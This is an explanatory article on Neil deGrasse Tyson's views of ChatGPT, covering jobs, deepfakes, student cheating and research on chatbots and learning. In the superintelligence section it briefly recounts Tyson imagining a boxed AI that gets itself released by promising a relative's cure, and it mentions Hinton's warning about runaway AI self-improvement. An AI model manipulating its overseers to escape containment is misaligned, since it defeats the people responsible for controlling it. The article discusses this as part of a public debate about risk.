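# Neil deGrasse Tyson on ChatGPT, generative AI and education

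## Generative AI as a tool: Tyson's general view since 2022

Neil deGrasse Tyson is an American astrophysicist, author and broadcaster. He directs the Hayden Planetarium at the American Museum of Natural History in New York and hosts StarTalk, a podcast and video show on science and popular culture. StarTalk's *About Dr. Neil deGrasse Tyson, PhD* lists about fifteen books and a doctorate in astrophysics from Columbia University. He talks about artificial intelligence as an educator and user, not as an AI researcher.

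Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, interviewers have regularly asked Tyson about generative AI, which is software trained on large collections of existing work to produce text, images, sound or video on request. He welcomes it as a tool but doubts that it can make truly original art. When students use it to cheat, he blames schools more than the students.

Most of his remarks run to a few sentences, but two conversations in 2026 gave him more room. In StarTalk's *The Origins of Artificial Intelligence with Geoffrey Hinton*, an episode from February, he and his co-hosts questioned a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024 for work on neural networks, the kind of software behind today's AI. The Singju Post published a transcript. On March 17 he chaired the debate that his museum holds every year in memory of the writer Isaac Asimov. The American Museum of Natural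 History's *2026 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2026) had six panelists:

- Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google
- Kate Crawford of the University of Southern California, whose book *Atlas of AI* describes the mines, data centers and low-paid labor behind the technology
- Latanya Sweeney of Harvard, a former chief technology officer of the Federal Trade Commission
- Chris Callison-Burch, who teaches AI at the University of Pennsylvania
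- Cynthia Rush, a statistician at Columbia
- Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Tyson opened by disclosing that he belongs to the authors' class action against Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude.

### What ChatGPT is

ChatGPT uses a large language model to write fluent replies to typed questions and instructions. The model is essentially a very long mathematical formula. Rush told the audience that writing it out would take a mile-high stack of paper, and Hinton said it has about a trillion adjustable numbers. To train the model, engineers give it a stretch of text and have it predict the next piece. They compare the prediction with the actual next piece, then adjust the numbers slightly so that the actual piece would score higher. They repeat this across a large part of the internet. According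 to Callison-Burch, the model learns how to use language, which words go together, facts about the world, and some rudimentary common sense.

In a second stage, developers train this predictor to be a helpful assistant and to refuse certain requests, such as for instructions on making weapons. They do this partly by paying people to rate its answers. Hinton has a low opinion of the method and compared it to writing a huge program full of bugs and then trying to fix them all.

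At the debate, Tyson described the process more simply, as "a statistical grabbing of words in the vicinity of topics," and Crawford agreed. A month earlier, Hinton had told him that the models do more than find words that sit near other words. The disagreement matters because a machine that only rearranges stock phrases threatens far fewer jobs than one that reasons.

### The argument from earlier machines

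Tyson gave his fullest early statement in May 2023. Two months before, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and more than a thousand others had signed a letter asking developers to pause the training of more powerful systems for six months. In a podcast interview, which Fox News' *Astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson warns AI could be 'nail in the coffin'* reported, he called a pause "completely unrealistic." Fox News Radio summed up the same interview as finding some fears real and many overblown. He also gave separate comments to Fox News Digital, and these, as Fox News printed them, come close to a complete argument:

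1. When computers outran the human ability to calculate, scientists and engineers embraced them and went on to deeper and more complex problems.
2. Computers can now handle language too, so people can hand over the writing that nobody wants to do and that hardly ever earns credit, such as manuals, brochures, figure captions and wiki pages.
3. Technology has made whole sectors obsolete since the industrial era began, yet more people have jobs than ever before and none of them make buggy whips. New work came that nobody had foreseen.
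4. People feel a strong urge to say that this time is different, because AI is starting to replace creativity as well. If that is inevitable, "then bring it on."

He concluded that trying to ban AI's progress would be futile and that people should instead push for "tools to tame it."

A month later he made the same case at greater length, and more heatedly, to the theologian Ilia Delio in *Star-struck and AI Futures with Neil deGrasse Tyson (Part 1)*, an episode of Hunger for Wholeness, a podcast on science and religion. He said astrophysicists had used neural networks for decades to make discoveries in more data than any human could compile. Phones were already finding the quickest way to grandma's house without human help. Computers had won at chess, Go and *Jeopardy!*, and hardly anyone panicked until they began to write essays and upset "the whole liberal arts world." Machines first replaced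 muscle, he said, which freed the body for other things, and now that they are replacing brain power, "I'll use my brain for other things."

His claim about scientists is the best supported of the four, since he is describing his own field. But astronomers chose to use computers, kept the interesting questions for themselves, and used the time they saved as they liked. A copywriter whose employer buys a chatbot has none of these advantages. Tyson came close to saying this when he told Delio that the people who develop a technology do not panic about it, and that everyone else encounters it only when it arrives. He meant this as reassurance, but it also suggests that scientists' calm is weak evidence of how other people will fare.

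Calculators are also more reliable than language models. A calculator gives the right answer, so nobody works the sum again by hand. Hinton explained on StarTalk that a language model constructs a plausible answer rather than looking up stored sentences, much as people reconstruct old memories, and some of the details come out wrong. He described the result as a not very good expert who sometimes tells fibs. These errors may not matter much in a brochure, but someone still has to check every line of a manual for a machine that can cut off a finger, so using the model saves less. Better models reduce the problem, but whoever publishes the manual is still responsible for it.

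None of this defeats the modest proposal that AI should write the captions. In CBS News' *Neil deGrasse Tyson on what AI lacks*, Tyson complained that AI's replies have no soul or personality, but captions don't need much of either. People are paid to write captions, however thankless the work, so the proposal depends on what he says about jobs.

### Buggy whips

The buggy-whip argument is historically sound. Cars replaced carriages, and at the 2026 debate Tyson named the auto repair shop as the business that grew up in place of the carriage trade. But the record number of jobs he cites is weaker evidence than it looks. A more populous world can have more workers even if a smaller share of its people can find work, and the total doesn't show how many whip makers never found another trade.

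Tyson was right that a new kind of job may appear even if nobody can picture it yet, but that does not mean people can count on one. In the past, new jobs replaced old ones because each machine did one sort of task and people moved to tasks it could not do. The question is whether that is still true.

Hinton thinks it may not be. In the February episode, Tyson reminded him that people had predicted mass unemployment when automation began, and that society then invented new things such as vacation resorts. Co-host Gary O'Reilly objected that this took decades. Tyson asked Hinton whether the speed was the problem, and Hinton said it was a big part of it. He added that a tractor replaces physical labor, so the people it displaces can do intellectual work, and asked where a call-center worker would go if a machine replaces intelligence. Tyson concluded that people would open up another line of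 work, "and then AI will do that."

By the March debate he was raising the worry himself. He told the buggy-whip story again, then said that this time change seemed to be coming faster than society could respond. He asked Soares whether people shouldn't worry about a whole class of unemployed who cannot buy what the AI is selling. Soares replied that economies can absorb enormous losses if they have time, and that farmers had gone from about 95 percent of the population to 2 percent without leaving everyone else idle. "That took a century, by the way," Tyson said, noting that Schmidt had been talking about new models every three months. Sweeney had made a similar point earlier in the evening, saying that society took decades to come to terms with cars and electricity, whereas AI now changes in months and policy in years.

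In 2023 Tyson called it a historical flaw in reasoning to presume that people whose jobs vanish will have nothing to do. Three years later he still believed that people had found other things to do in the past, but he no longer treated that as a guarantee that they would do so again.

Crawford then objected to the comparison, warning that historical analogies are easy to make if one ignores what has changed. When the loom replaced the weaver and the car replaced the horse, she said, people expected to lose menial tasks and gain time for creative and intellectual work. Now machines are taking over that work, and programmers were among the first to lose their jobs.

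Tyson had already given a partial answer to this objection in 2023. Machines have long done mental work, such as calculating orbits, choosing routes and playing chess, without putting everyone out of work. Hinton's version of the objection is harder to answer because it concerns the range of tasks a machine can do. A chess program replaces people only at chess, but a system that can learn most office tasks leaves people much less work to move to, and it may learn new tasks as fast as people invent them. How much work is left depends on how general the systems become, which we can't infer from the history of buggy whips.

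Schmidt agreed with Tyson's earlier view. He said forecasts of mass unemployment had always been wrong, for the reasons Tyson had given, though he granted that some people do get hurt. Callison-Burch thought the outcome depended partly on employers. If AI makes everyone twice as productive, a company can do twice as much with the same staff or the same amount with half of them, and he urged the business owners in the room to choose growth. Tyson replied dryly that AI might make half as many people twice as productive. Apart from Crawford's example of the programmers, the panel relied mostly on forecasts.

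He has had less patience with alarm among artists. In TMZ's *Neil deGrasse Tyson Says A.I. Ain't Funny Enough to Replace Comics* (2025), he recalled that they had kept quiet while robots took assembly-line jobs, and asked, "where was their sympathy when other people were losing their jobs?" His complaint about consistency is fair, but it doesn't address whether the jobs will come back. It also assumes that the factory workers' loss deserved sympathy, which is slightly at odds with the cheerful version of the buggy-whip story.

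### Fakes

In the May 2023 podcast, Tyson called AI's ability to fake things, including a person's voice, its "immediate threat." He wondered whether the fakes might become so good that nobody would trust the internet for anything and people would have to shut it down. "Maybe it's the final nail in the coffin in the internet," he said, adding that thirty years had been a good run and that this might even be AI's greatest gift. He introduced the idea with "part of me wonders," so it is better read as a musing than as a forecast, but the reasoning behind it is serious, since fakes can't fool people who distrust everything.

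A few weeks later, a writer for the trade publication InformationWeek heard a similar assumption in Tyson's keynote at the Rev 4 conference. InformationWeek's *DOS Won't Hunt* accepted much of what he said about navigation apps and saved labor, and noted that he wanted some checks and balances. But it argued that he presumed too much about what the public would embrace or reject, since people might willingly accept misinformation.

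Tyson's own experience has since supported the InformationWeek writer's view. He has become a frequent subject of deepfakes, which are synthetic videos, images or recordings that make real people appear to say or do things they did not. "I didn't think much about deepfakes until I got deep-faked," he said, as quoted in ISPR's *Neil deGrasse Tyson shows how AI deepfakes can be used to mislead*, which reproduced press coverage from November 2025. The occasion was a StarTalk episode that opened with a deepfake of Tyson announcing that the Earth might be flat, after which the real Tyson lowered his phone and disowned the clip. According to The Daily Dot's *Neil deGrasse Tyson shows how AI can be used to mislead*, he said that friends had fallen for such clips, including the actor Terry Crews, who texted him to praise a science video Tyson never made. Tyson estimated that the clips typically distort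 his science by about 15 percent, which may be more insidious than a flat-Earth claim because viewers have no obvious reason to doubt them.

His guest that day was Alex Cosoi of the security company Bitdefender, who described a case in Hong Kong in which scammers impersonated executives in a video meeting and got staff to transfer $25 million. Tyson asked whether detection tools might one day fail. Cosoi replied that people may one day find a fake more appealing even after a tool has told them it is fake. His warning may reflect a commercial interest, since Bitdefender sells protection against scams and is promoted on the page for another StarTalk episode, *Deepfakes and the War on Truth with Bogdan Botezatu*. Still, if Cosoi is right, better detection will not bring about the mass rejection that Tyson expected in 2023.

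If people distrusted all footage, forgeries would not fool them, but they would also lose the use of real footage. Hany Farid, a specialist in image analysis at Berkeley whom Fox News quoted alongside Tyson, described a "lingering doubt" whenever he now sees a president or a reporter speak. Tyson later suggested to Cosoi that platforms could require permission to use a person's likeness, similar to rules that had just been announced for the video generator Sora 2. Cosoi doubted that all competitors would do the same. At the March debate, Tyson said that fakes of him matter less than fakes of politicians, because he cannot declare war on another country.

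### What he would hold back

Tyson expressed a smaller reservation in an aside at the debate. Callison-Burch had just described how developers train a model to behave as, for example, an encouraging tutor. "I'd rather train other humans," Tyson said. He called this a personal bias and immediately granted that the effort might be worthwhile for people who were going to use the result. But the remark fits his view of a tool as something that does dull work so that people can spend their time on something better, which for Tyson, who runs a planetarium, includes teaching.

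The only AI Tyson rejects outright is superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms the best humans at every mental task. He told Hinton that a few years ago his solution was to lock such an AI in a box. Then he imagined it promising a cure for a sick relative if he let it out to tell the doctors, and he realized that he would open the box. Closing the debate, he said that people soon take each advance in AI for granted, as they did with Siri and GPS, and he expected "much more AI just folded into our lives" by 2030. But he agreed with Soares about superintelligence: "that branch of AI is lethal," no one should build it, and everyone should agree to that by treaty. He thought the danger would bring countries to negotiate, as the prospect of mutual destruction had done with the nuclear powers. The clip spread widely online. TechRadar's *That branch of AI is lethal* pointed out that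 software crosses borders more easily than bombs do. Soares holds that a ban could spare self-driving cars and drug discovery, but the general-purpose models that companies are trying to make smarter are the same ones that write the captions, so negotiators would also have to decide how capable is too capable. The treaty proposal is less of a reversal than it seems, because Tyson's complaint in 2023 was that a signed letter would not stop countries that cared about AI, and a treaty is at least addressed to countries.

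Tyson kept to this division between the useful and the lethal in his remarks later in 2026. At the end of August he joined a Fox comedy panel on whether technology can surpass human intelligence. Addvensky (2026), in *Neil deGrasse Tyson*, summarized his contribution as getting AI to solve its own problem. He had already proposed to Hinton that AI work out how to use less energy so that people could have more of it. Hinton warned him that AI improving AI might become a runaway process. Tyson had also joked about this kind of solution himself, asking "what could go wrong?" when Schmidt told the March debate that AI would control AI.

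In September, new warnings from inside the industry revived the debate over whether AI threatens human survival, as PBS News' *What to know about recent dire AI predictions and calls for safeguards* (2026) reported. A TMZ reporter asked Tyson about them in New York on September 17. According to TMZ's *Neil deGrasse Tyson Says Not All A.I. Is Bad* (2026), he acknowledged the risk but saw far more good in AI than bad, and he called on company heads and world leaders to put guardrails on the "edge" of the technology. Good uses may well outnumber bad ones, but one of the bad ones could be extinction, which is presumably why he wants the edge treated separately. In November, in Fox News Radio's *"We're All Going to Die"!?* (2026), he called global guardrails essential and said that he would choose the future if he had a time machine.

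He rarely says what the guardrails would be. The most concrete example comes from before ChatGPT, when he sat on the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory group chaired by Schmidt. The board drafted a code of ethics for AI in warfare, and Tyson told the March audience that he was quite proud of it. As Schmidt summarized it, any automated use of lethal force needed prior testing, limits in time and space, and a human overseer who knew in advance what the system would do. The Pentagon adopted the code. But when Tyson asked Hinton in February whether an enemy without such scruples would have a speed advantage, Hinton said yes. Hinton also suspected that the American military no longer insists on a human in each decision to kill and now promises only "human oversight," which he called much vaguer.

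## Why students have ChatGPT write their essays: grades and learning

Tyson holds that students cheat, including by having ChatGPT write their essays, because school systems value grades more than students value learning. Inayat (2013), in *Why Study When You Can Cheat And Pass With Flying Colours?*, quoted a version of this explanation about exams in May 2013, nine and a half years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

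He has repeated the line ever since with small changes. On September 6, 2017, he tweeted that "the system values high grades more than students value learning," and a page at Miami University (2017) reproduced the tweet. YouthSense, an Australian site for young people, later wrote about a video from the YouTube channel Valuetainment in which he applied the line to ChatGPT. The video probably dates from early 2023, since its title calls OpenAI a $29 billion company, a valuation reported that January. In May 2023 he made the point to Fox News as a question about a term paper, asking "should we blame the student" or an education system that had put grades first for a century.

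In May 2025 Tyson posted the line on Bluesky, this time about students who cheat "using AI or by any other means." It came up again later that year in the StarTalk episode *Your Brain on ChatGPT with Nataliya Kosmyna*, whose guest is an MIT researcher who studies how chatbots affect the brain. The transcript doesn't name the speakers, but the wording is Tyson's and the next speaker addresses "Neil." He called it a bit of a silver lining that AI exposes what schools value.

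Tyson's criticism of grades extends beyond cheating. In a clip shared in Ride the Wave Foundation's *How schools are failing* (2014), he said the education system "rewards high GPAs," while life rewards tenacity. A year later, he told Elon University students that GPAs matter little after college and that school should train people to be curious, the university reported.

### The argument in steps

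Tyson has only ever given the argument in a sentence or two. Spelled out, it is that schools reward grades whether or not students have learned anything, and students pursue whatever is rewarded. A chatbot can now produce gradable work with almost no effort from the student. So when a student hands that work in, much of the blame belongs to the people who set up the rewards.

Tyson's line compares what schools value with what students value, so the outcome depends partly on the student. Someone who cared enough about the subject would write the essay whatever the school rewarded. Tyson addressed students' lack of interest in a 2022 tweet, saying that some educators who complain that students don't want to learn should consider that "maybe I suck at my job." *When Hit Dogs Are Hurt And Holler* (Philly's 7th Ward, 2022) reported that the tweet angered teachers, and defended Tyson because he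 had written "some." If he is right, schools can be responsible for students' lack of interest as well as for the emphasis on grades, though a bored student may also just dislike the subject.

ChatGPT lowered the price of having an essay written. In Scientific American's 2023 article *ChatGPT Can Get Good Grades. What Should Educators Do about It?*, Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School pointed out that thousands of people in Kenya had been selling essay-writing services to students before ChatGPT. The chatbot did the same work for free, and it could already earn decent marks. In a study the magazine described, graders compared ChatGPT's answers with students' answers in 32 university courses without knowing which were which, and ChatGPT did as well or better in nine. Models have become much better since. In 2026 the hosts of the podcast This Week in Startups discussed a New York Times report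 that AI agents were undermining online courses, mainly those with recorded lectures and no live contact with the professor.

### Fooling the system and fooling yourself

In the Valuetainment video, Tyson said that school is about learning, so anyone who has a bot write their papers "didn't learn a thing." He said such a student would get a degree by fooling the system but end up "an idiot," and should ask whether they had fooled themselves too.

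Research on cheating before ChatGPT gives Tyson some support. Physics Today's *Cheaters pay the price on physics exams* (2010) described a study, co-authored by the MIT physicist David Pritchard, in which college students who regularly copied their physics homework were three times as likely to fail the class. Students who were already struggling may copy more, so copying may not explain the whole gap.

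The two arguments seem to hold different people responsible. They are compatible if the second is only advice, because a student can respond to a bad incentive and still lose by it. But when Tyson says that students may be fooling themselves, he implies that they could know better and act differently, which would make them partly to blame. A teacher writing in Educational Transformer's *Increase Meaning, Decrease Cheating* (2013) accepted both arguments. The teacher wrote that a student who cheats "has to own that," but that a love affair with grades and test scores also damages schools. More of the teacher's advanced composition students dreamed of getting an A than of writing meaningful essays.

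The warning is also less persuasive if high grades help students get opportunities. Inayat described a university that first asked students who wanted to join an exchange program whether their GPA was above 3.5. A student there who cheats may learn less and still get a place. Tyson may be right that nobody asks about GPAs later in life, but they may still matter when students apply for their first internship.

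### What students say about their motives

Students cite grades, among other reasons, when researchers ask why people cheat. Inside Higher Ed surveyed 1,047 students in 2025, according to Academica's *Inside Higher Ed survey outlines student opinions on AI*. Pressure to perform was the top explanation for cheating, at 37 percent, followed by lack of time at 27 percent, as SSB Crack News' *Inside Higher Ed Survey Reveals Student Perspectives on Generative AI* (2025) reported. Only 6 percent blamed unclear policies. The students were mostly explaining their peers' behavior, so they may have been franker, but they were also partly guessing.

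In January 2026, Packback, which sells teaching software to colleges, got different answers from a survey of nearly 700 college students. Among those who use AI as a shortcut, 46 percent cited lack of time, 43 percent said they didn't know enough about the topic, and 42 percent said it didn't interest them. None of these is the grade. Tyson could reply that the grade is behind all three, because a student with no time and no interest would skip an ungraded essay. That is probably true, but it explains only why students hand something in, not why they cheat instead of handing in a bad essay of their own.

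Igor Chirikov, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Maya L. Kapoor in an interview that students at selective universities need a near-perfect GPA for an internship or graduate school, and are under pressure to finish quickly because college is expensive. AI lets them replace an all-nighter with half an hour's work. This is close to Tyson's view, except that much of the pressure comes from employers and tuition fees, and would remain even if a school cared less about grades.

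Some students also excuse cheating by saying that everyone else does it. *60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now 'Normal'* (Small, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 American teenagers in which nearly 60 percent said that students at their school use chatbots to cheat very or somewhat often. Only 10 percent said they relied on chatbots for most or all of their own schoolwork. The two questions are too different to compare strictly, but a student who hears that cheating is normal may feel foolish for being honest.

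The research closest to Tyson's claim comes from psychologists who distinguish students who want to master a skill from students who want the mark. Kui Xie of Michigan State University told Scientific American that students who want mastery have no reason to cheat, while those who want the mark are liable to use any tool that helps. He suggested fewer grades and more individual feedback. But plenty of students want both the skill and the mark. Bilger's *As AI Replaces Learning, Concerns Grow* retells the story of Wendy, a freshman who told New York Magazine that she enjoys writing but relies on AI for her essays because it gets her better grades. One of her AI-written essays opened with the question of how far schooling hinders students' ability to think critically. Xie's account implies that her enjoyment of writing should have kept her from using AI this way, but on Tyson's the outcome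 depends on which motive is stronger, and for Wendy it was the grade.

### Cheating before and after ChatGPT

Cheating was common long before ChatGPT, as one would expect if grades cause it. An article on the news site Spill cited a 2020 report in which 64 percent of 70,000 American high school students admitted cheating on a test and 58 percent admitted plagiarism.

ChatGPT did not increase cheating much at first. *Cheating in the age of generative AI* (Lee, Pope and colleagues, 2024) compared anonymous surveys from three high schools before and after ChatGPT's release and found that self-reported cheating stayed roughly stable. In 2023 surveys of more than 40 high schools, noted by beSpacific, 60 to 70 percent of students said they had recently cheated, about the same as in earlier years. Members of the same Stanford group later reported in Phi Delta Kappan that between 21 and 30 percent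 of students in 2019, depending on the type of school, had copied or paraphrased a few sentences without credit in the past month, compared with 25 to 31 percent in 2023. Over the next two school years, nine in ten students did not report having AI write a whole paper. The researchers concluded that AI had changed how students cheated more than how much they cheated.

This fits Tyson's phrase about "any other means." It fits less well with the idea that a free chatbot tempts students who would otherwise be honest, because cheating should have jumped when the price fell. Many students seem to set their own limits. According to a research paper covered in Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds*, most students who use AI are honest most of the time. Nearly all students work for grades, so grades alone cannot explain why some cheat and others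 don't.

These figures go out of date quickly. In May 2026 Chirikov and his colleagues published the largest study of undergraduates so far, covering more than 95,000 students at 20 public research universities, but the students had answered in the spring of 2024. Chirikov told Kapoor that the survey already felt "from a past life." At least 9 percent of the students who used AI had used it to cheat. The share was 7 percent among monthly users and 26 percent among daily users, though Chirikov could not tell whether frequent use leads to cheating or students who cheat use AI more. Chen, Lee and colleagues surveyed 4,354 high school students for *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots* (2026) at about the same time as Chirikov's survey.

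Students use AI much more now than they did then. The RAND Corporation found that the share using it for homework rose from 48 percent in May 2025 to 62 percent that December, as MeriTalk reported. In Britain, *New HEPI and Kortext Report* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) found that 94 percent of 1,054 undergraduates used generative AI to help with assessed work. Much of this is not cheating by most people's standards. Only about 5 percent of the students in Packback's survey said they always or often had AI write a full assignment. But in the Stanford group's data for 2024–25, 49 percent of high school students used AI to come up with ideas and 40 percent used it to revise their work. Teachers disagree about whether these uses are allowed, and a survey about copied sentences will miss most of them.

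Transcripts provide evidence that doesn't depend on students admitting to cheating. Chirikov examined the grades of more than 500,000 students at a large research university in Texas from 2018 to 2025. *Grade inflation much higher in ‘AI-exposed’ degrees* (Groves, 2026) reports that the share of A grades in courses whose writing tasks AI could do rose by 13 percentage points, or 30 percent, from its 2022 level. Permitted help would also raise grades, so the increase doesn't measure cheating, but it does suggest that an A in those courses is now weaker evidence of what a student can do alone.

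### What the grade is for

That is a problem for colleges and employers, which use grades to judge applicants they have never met. Tyson overlooks this use when he talks as if schools valued grades for their own sake. Chirikov said the credential becomes harder to trust if every student gets an excellent grade. Employers who could no longer rely on grades might instead use the name of the school or personal connections, which would hardly be fairer.

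Math with Bad Drawings' *It's Obvious Why Students Cheat; We Just Can't Agree on the Reason* (2017) compared students who care only about grades to job applicants who want the job only because it pays, and called it unfair to blame either. It also traced cheating to assessments that are both high-stakes and "game-able." Tyson's line addresses only the stakes. A school could also keep the grade and make it harder to fake, and Tyson came close to this idea on StarTalk when he imagined teachers having to quiz students in person.

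A harder objection to blaming grades is that people also hand over writing that nobody grades. Tyson would leave thankless writing, such as manuals and captions, to computers, and many students would consider a five-paragraph essay thankless too. Kosmyna gave a more general reason on StarTalk, saying that the brain looks for shortcuts. She doubted that many students would stay in a chatbot's study mode when they could return to plain answers by pressing one button.

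### One essay, set twice

Kelly Gibson, a high school teacher in rural Oregon, told Fortune (2025) that she used to give her students two weeks to write an essay at home. Doing that now, she said, would be "almost begging teenagers to cheat." Suppose a teacher still assigns a take-home essay on social class in *The Great Gatsby* to two classes. The essay counts for a fifth of the term's grade in the first class, while the second gets no grade but spends a lesson discussing what each student wrote.

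On Tyson's account, students in the first class will use a chatbot if they want the grade more than they want to understand the novel. That could be many of them, since the essay counts for a fifth of the term grade. In the second class the essay isn't graded, so students with any interest in the book should write their own. Those with no interest gain nothing by faking an essay and may not write one at all.

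But some students in the second class will still be short of time, and some will be afraid of looking stupid in front of their friends. If many of them used a chatbot, grades would be at most part of the explanation. If few did, that still wouldn't confirm Tyson's claim, because the second class not only has no grade but also has a discussion, in which a student who hasn't read the book will struggle. To separate the two effects, the teacher could have a third class write the essay for a grade and then discuss it. If those students also wrote their own essays, the teacher could keep the grade.

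## What chatbots do to learning, and how schools now test it

In his May 2023 comments to Fox News, Tyson suggested that teachers who feared AI cheating could see it as an opportunity. ChatGPT, he said, may be "the long-needed, long-awaited force" to reform how and why people value what they learn in school. Such a reform would require schools to change what they reward, rather than only guard the old assignments against chatbots. How much they need to change depends on what students lose when a chatbot writes for them, since schools could stop assigning essays if students lose nothing.

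### The MIT essay study

The best-known attempt to measure the loss is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), from the MIT Media Lab, where Tyson's StarTalk guest Nataliya Kosmyna is a research scientist. The researchers recruited 54 adults, most of them students, from five universities around Boston. Participants had 20 minutes to write an essay on an SAT question, such as whether works of art can change people's lives. The researchers randomly assigned 18 people to use only ChatGPT, 18 to search the web with AI answers switched off, and 18 to use no tools. Everyone kept the same condition for three sessions, with new questions each time.

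Participants wore headsets with 32 electrodes, which recorded the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. The team used the recordings to estimate connectivity, a measure of how strongly the signal at one electrode predicts the signal at another. Connectivity was strongest overall in people who wrote unaided, weaker in those who searched the web and weakest in ChatGPT users.

After each essay, an interviewer asked the writers to quote a sentence from it without looking. In a fourth session, 18 people came back and swapped conditions: nine former ChatGPT users wrote unaided, and nine who had written unaided used ChatGPT. These are the numbers who quoted correctly:

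| Session | With ChatGPT | With a search engine | Without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 18 | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| 2 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| 3 | 12 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| 4 (conditions swapped) | 1 of 9 | none took part | 7 of 9 |

On StarTalk, Kosmyna stressed the first session, in which 83 percent of the ChatGPT users could not quote anything from their essays. No participant had known they would be asked to. By the second session they did know, and most of the ChatGPT users could quote their essays, although they were still using ChatGPT. So using the chatbot had not made them unable to remember their essays. They probably paid little attention to the wording until they had a reason to.

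ChatGPT users also felt less ownership of their essays. In the first session, 16 of the 18 people who wrote unaided considered the essay entirely their own, compared with nine of the 18 who used ChatGPT. Three ChatGPT users said none of it was theirs.

The paper's subtitle refers to "cognitive debt," the idea that saving effort now does harm later. The evidence for lasting harm comes from the fourth session and is thin. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker connectivity than the unaided group had in its second and third sessions, but stronger connectivity than that group had in its first. The first session is arguably the fairer comparison because the former ChatGPT users were also writing unaided for the first time in the study, although they had the advantage of choosing a topic they had already written about. Seven of the nine quoted correctly, and their essays scored well with both the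 human teachers and an AI judge. Poor recall was associated with using ChatGPT that day rather than in earlier months.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) criticized the study's statistics in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*. They calculated that a study of this design needed about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. Kosmyna's team also ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain recordings without clearly explaining how it chose them or how it corrected for false positives, which become more likely with every test. Even a real drop in connectivity might reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation rather than less thinking.

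Stanković and colleagues also doubted that reciting a sentence is a good measure of learning. The interviewers had asked participants to summarize their arguments, which would have been a better measure, but the paper doesn't report the results. People who used a search engine remembered their essays about as well as people who used no tools, so using a tool for part of the work doesn't always hurt recall.

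On the *Your Brain on ChatGPT* website, the researchers describe their findings as preliminary and warn that they may not apply to other chatbots, tasks or groups of people. After headlines announced that ChatGPT makes people dumber, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) asked journalists in *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"* not to use words like "dumb" or "brain rot." Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'* also set out to correct those headlines. Tyson's co-host Chuck Nice used similar language when he closed the StarTalk episode by recommending chatbots to anyone who wants to be "a dumbass."

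### Does offloading free the mind?

Psychologists use the term "cognitive offloading" for handing a mental task to a tool. On StarTalk, Kosmyna said it might interfere with learning because people remember little of what arrives without effort and give up on what is too hard, so they learn best from material that makes them struggle somewhat. A student who asks a chatbot for the finished essay avoids that struggle. Nice compared the right level of difficulty for learning to that of video games, whose designers try to make each level just hard enough to keep people playing.

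One of the hosts then asked whether AI might free up mental energy for other uses. Tyson appears to be the one who answered, "That's my hope in all of this," because the speaker went on to tell the story of the buggy-whip maker who becomes an expert in something else. Kosmyna replied that there were no data showing that AI frees up any mental energy. She said that people who use a chatbot for research still have to check the results, and that the brain takes time to switch tasks. She also mentioned research linking heavy GPS use to poorer spatial memory, and a medical study in which doctors got worse at spotting signs of disease after several months of working with AI.

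Tyson's hope is more reasonable for his own examples than for schoolwork. A company loses little by having a computer write a manual, because nobody writes manuals for practice, but practice is the main reason teachers assign essays. The doctors are a harder case for Tyson because they had already learned the skill and still lost some of it. That may not matter if the tool is always available and always right, but a doctor who can no longer spot the disease can't easily tell when the tool has missed it.

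Later in the episode Tyson asked about a more extreme kind of offloading, a brain implant that could put information from the internet directly into someone's head. Nobody would then have to open a hundred books to know it, he said. The others thought of *The Matrix*, whose hero has kung fu loaded into his brain. Kosmyna objected that the hero had received kung fu but hadn't learned it. "Who cares?" one of the hosts replied, asking why he should struggle as his grandfather had if the knowledge was in his brain and he could get at it. Kosmyna answered that nobody knows whether people could use knowledge from an implant, and the hosts settled on "working knowledge" for what she meant.

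The host has a point. If an upload really gave people the ability to fight, argue or diagnose, few would miss the struggle to learn, which would only have been a means to that ability. But a chatbot doesn't provide any such ability. A student with a finished essay on a phone may be lost as soon as someone asks a question the essay doesn't answer.

### Evidence from experiments and test scores

*Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) summarizes a randomized experiment that tested this gap between having a good essay and knowing the subject. The 117 participants had help from ChatGPT, a human expert or a set of checklists, or had no help. The ChatGPT group produced the highest-scoring essays but showed no matching gain in knowledge or in the ability to apply it elsewhere. This doesn't show that they learned less than the others, but a teacher who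 saw only the essays would have overestimated what they had learned.

*PAUSE* (2026) provides some evidence of an actual loss of learning. It analyzes 3.2 million interactions over ten years with an adaptive tutor, software that adjusts its problems to the student. After ChatGPT's release, students spent far less time on the kinds of problems that AI can answer, and later did worse on supervised questions that tested what they had retained. This was not an experiment, and other things changed in those years. But a general loss of interest in studying should have affected every kind of problem, so the pattern points to chatbots. It also bears on Tyson's hope about freed mental energy, since whatever these students did with the time they saved did not make up for the missing practice.

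The largest body of data comes from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries that runs PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. Results from the 2025 round came out in September 2026. In OECD countries, 46 percent of students used chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. According to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026), students who never or almost never had AI draft their writing assignments averaged 509 points in science, compared with 481 for those who did so daily or almost daily.

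The 28-point gap does not show that chatbots lowered anyone's score. Weaker students may ask chatbots for more help. Education International, a federation of teachers' unions, noted in its summary of the results that students who avoid chatbots for schoolwork are also more likely to report seeking help. These students may have better study habits to begin with. Chatbots also did not start the decline in scores. *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down* (Hong, 2026) reports that PISA results have been falling since 2003, long before ChatGPT.

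How often students use chatbots, and for what, also seems to matter. Hong reported that, for several common tasks, students who used AI between once a month and twice a week scored higher in science than either those who rarely used it or those who used it almost every day. The advantage was clearest for summarizing assigned reading and doing preliminary research on a new topic. The OECD cautioned that these results, too, may reflect who uses AI and how. For example, a sensible student may use a chatbot moderately and also do well in science, without either causing the other.

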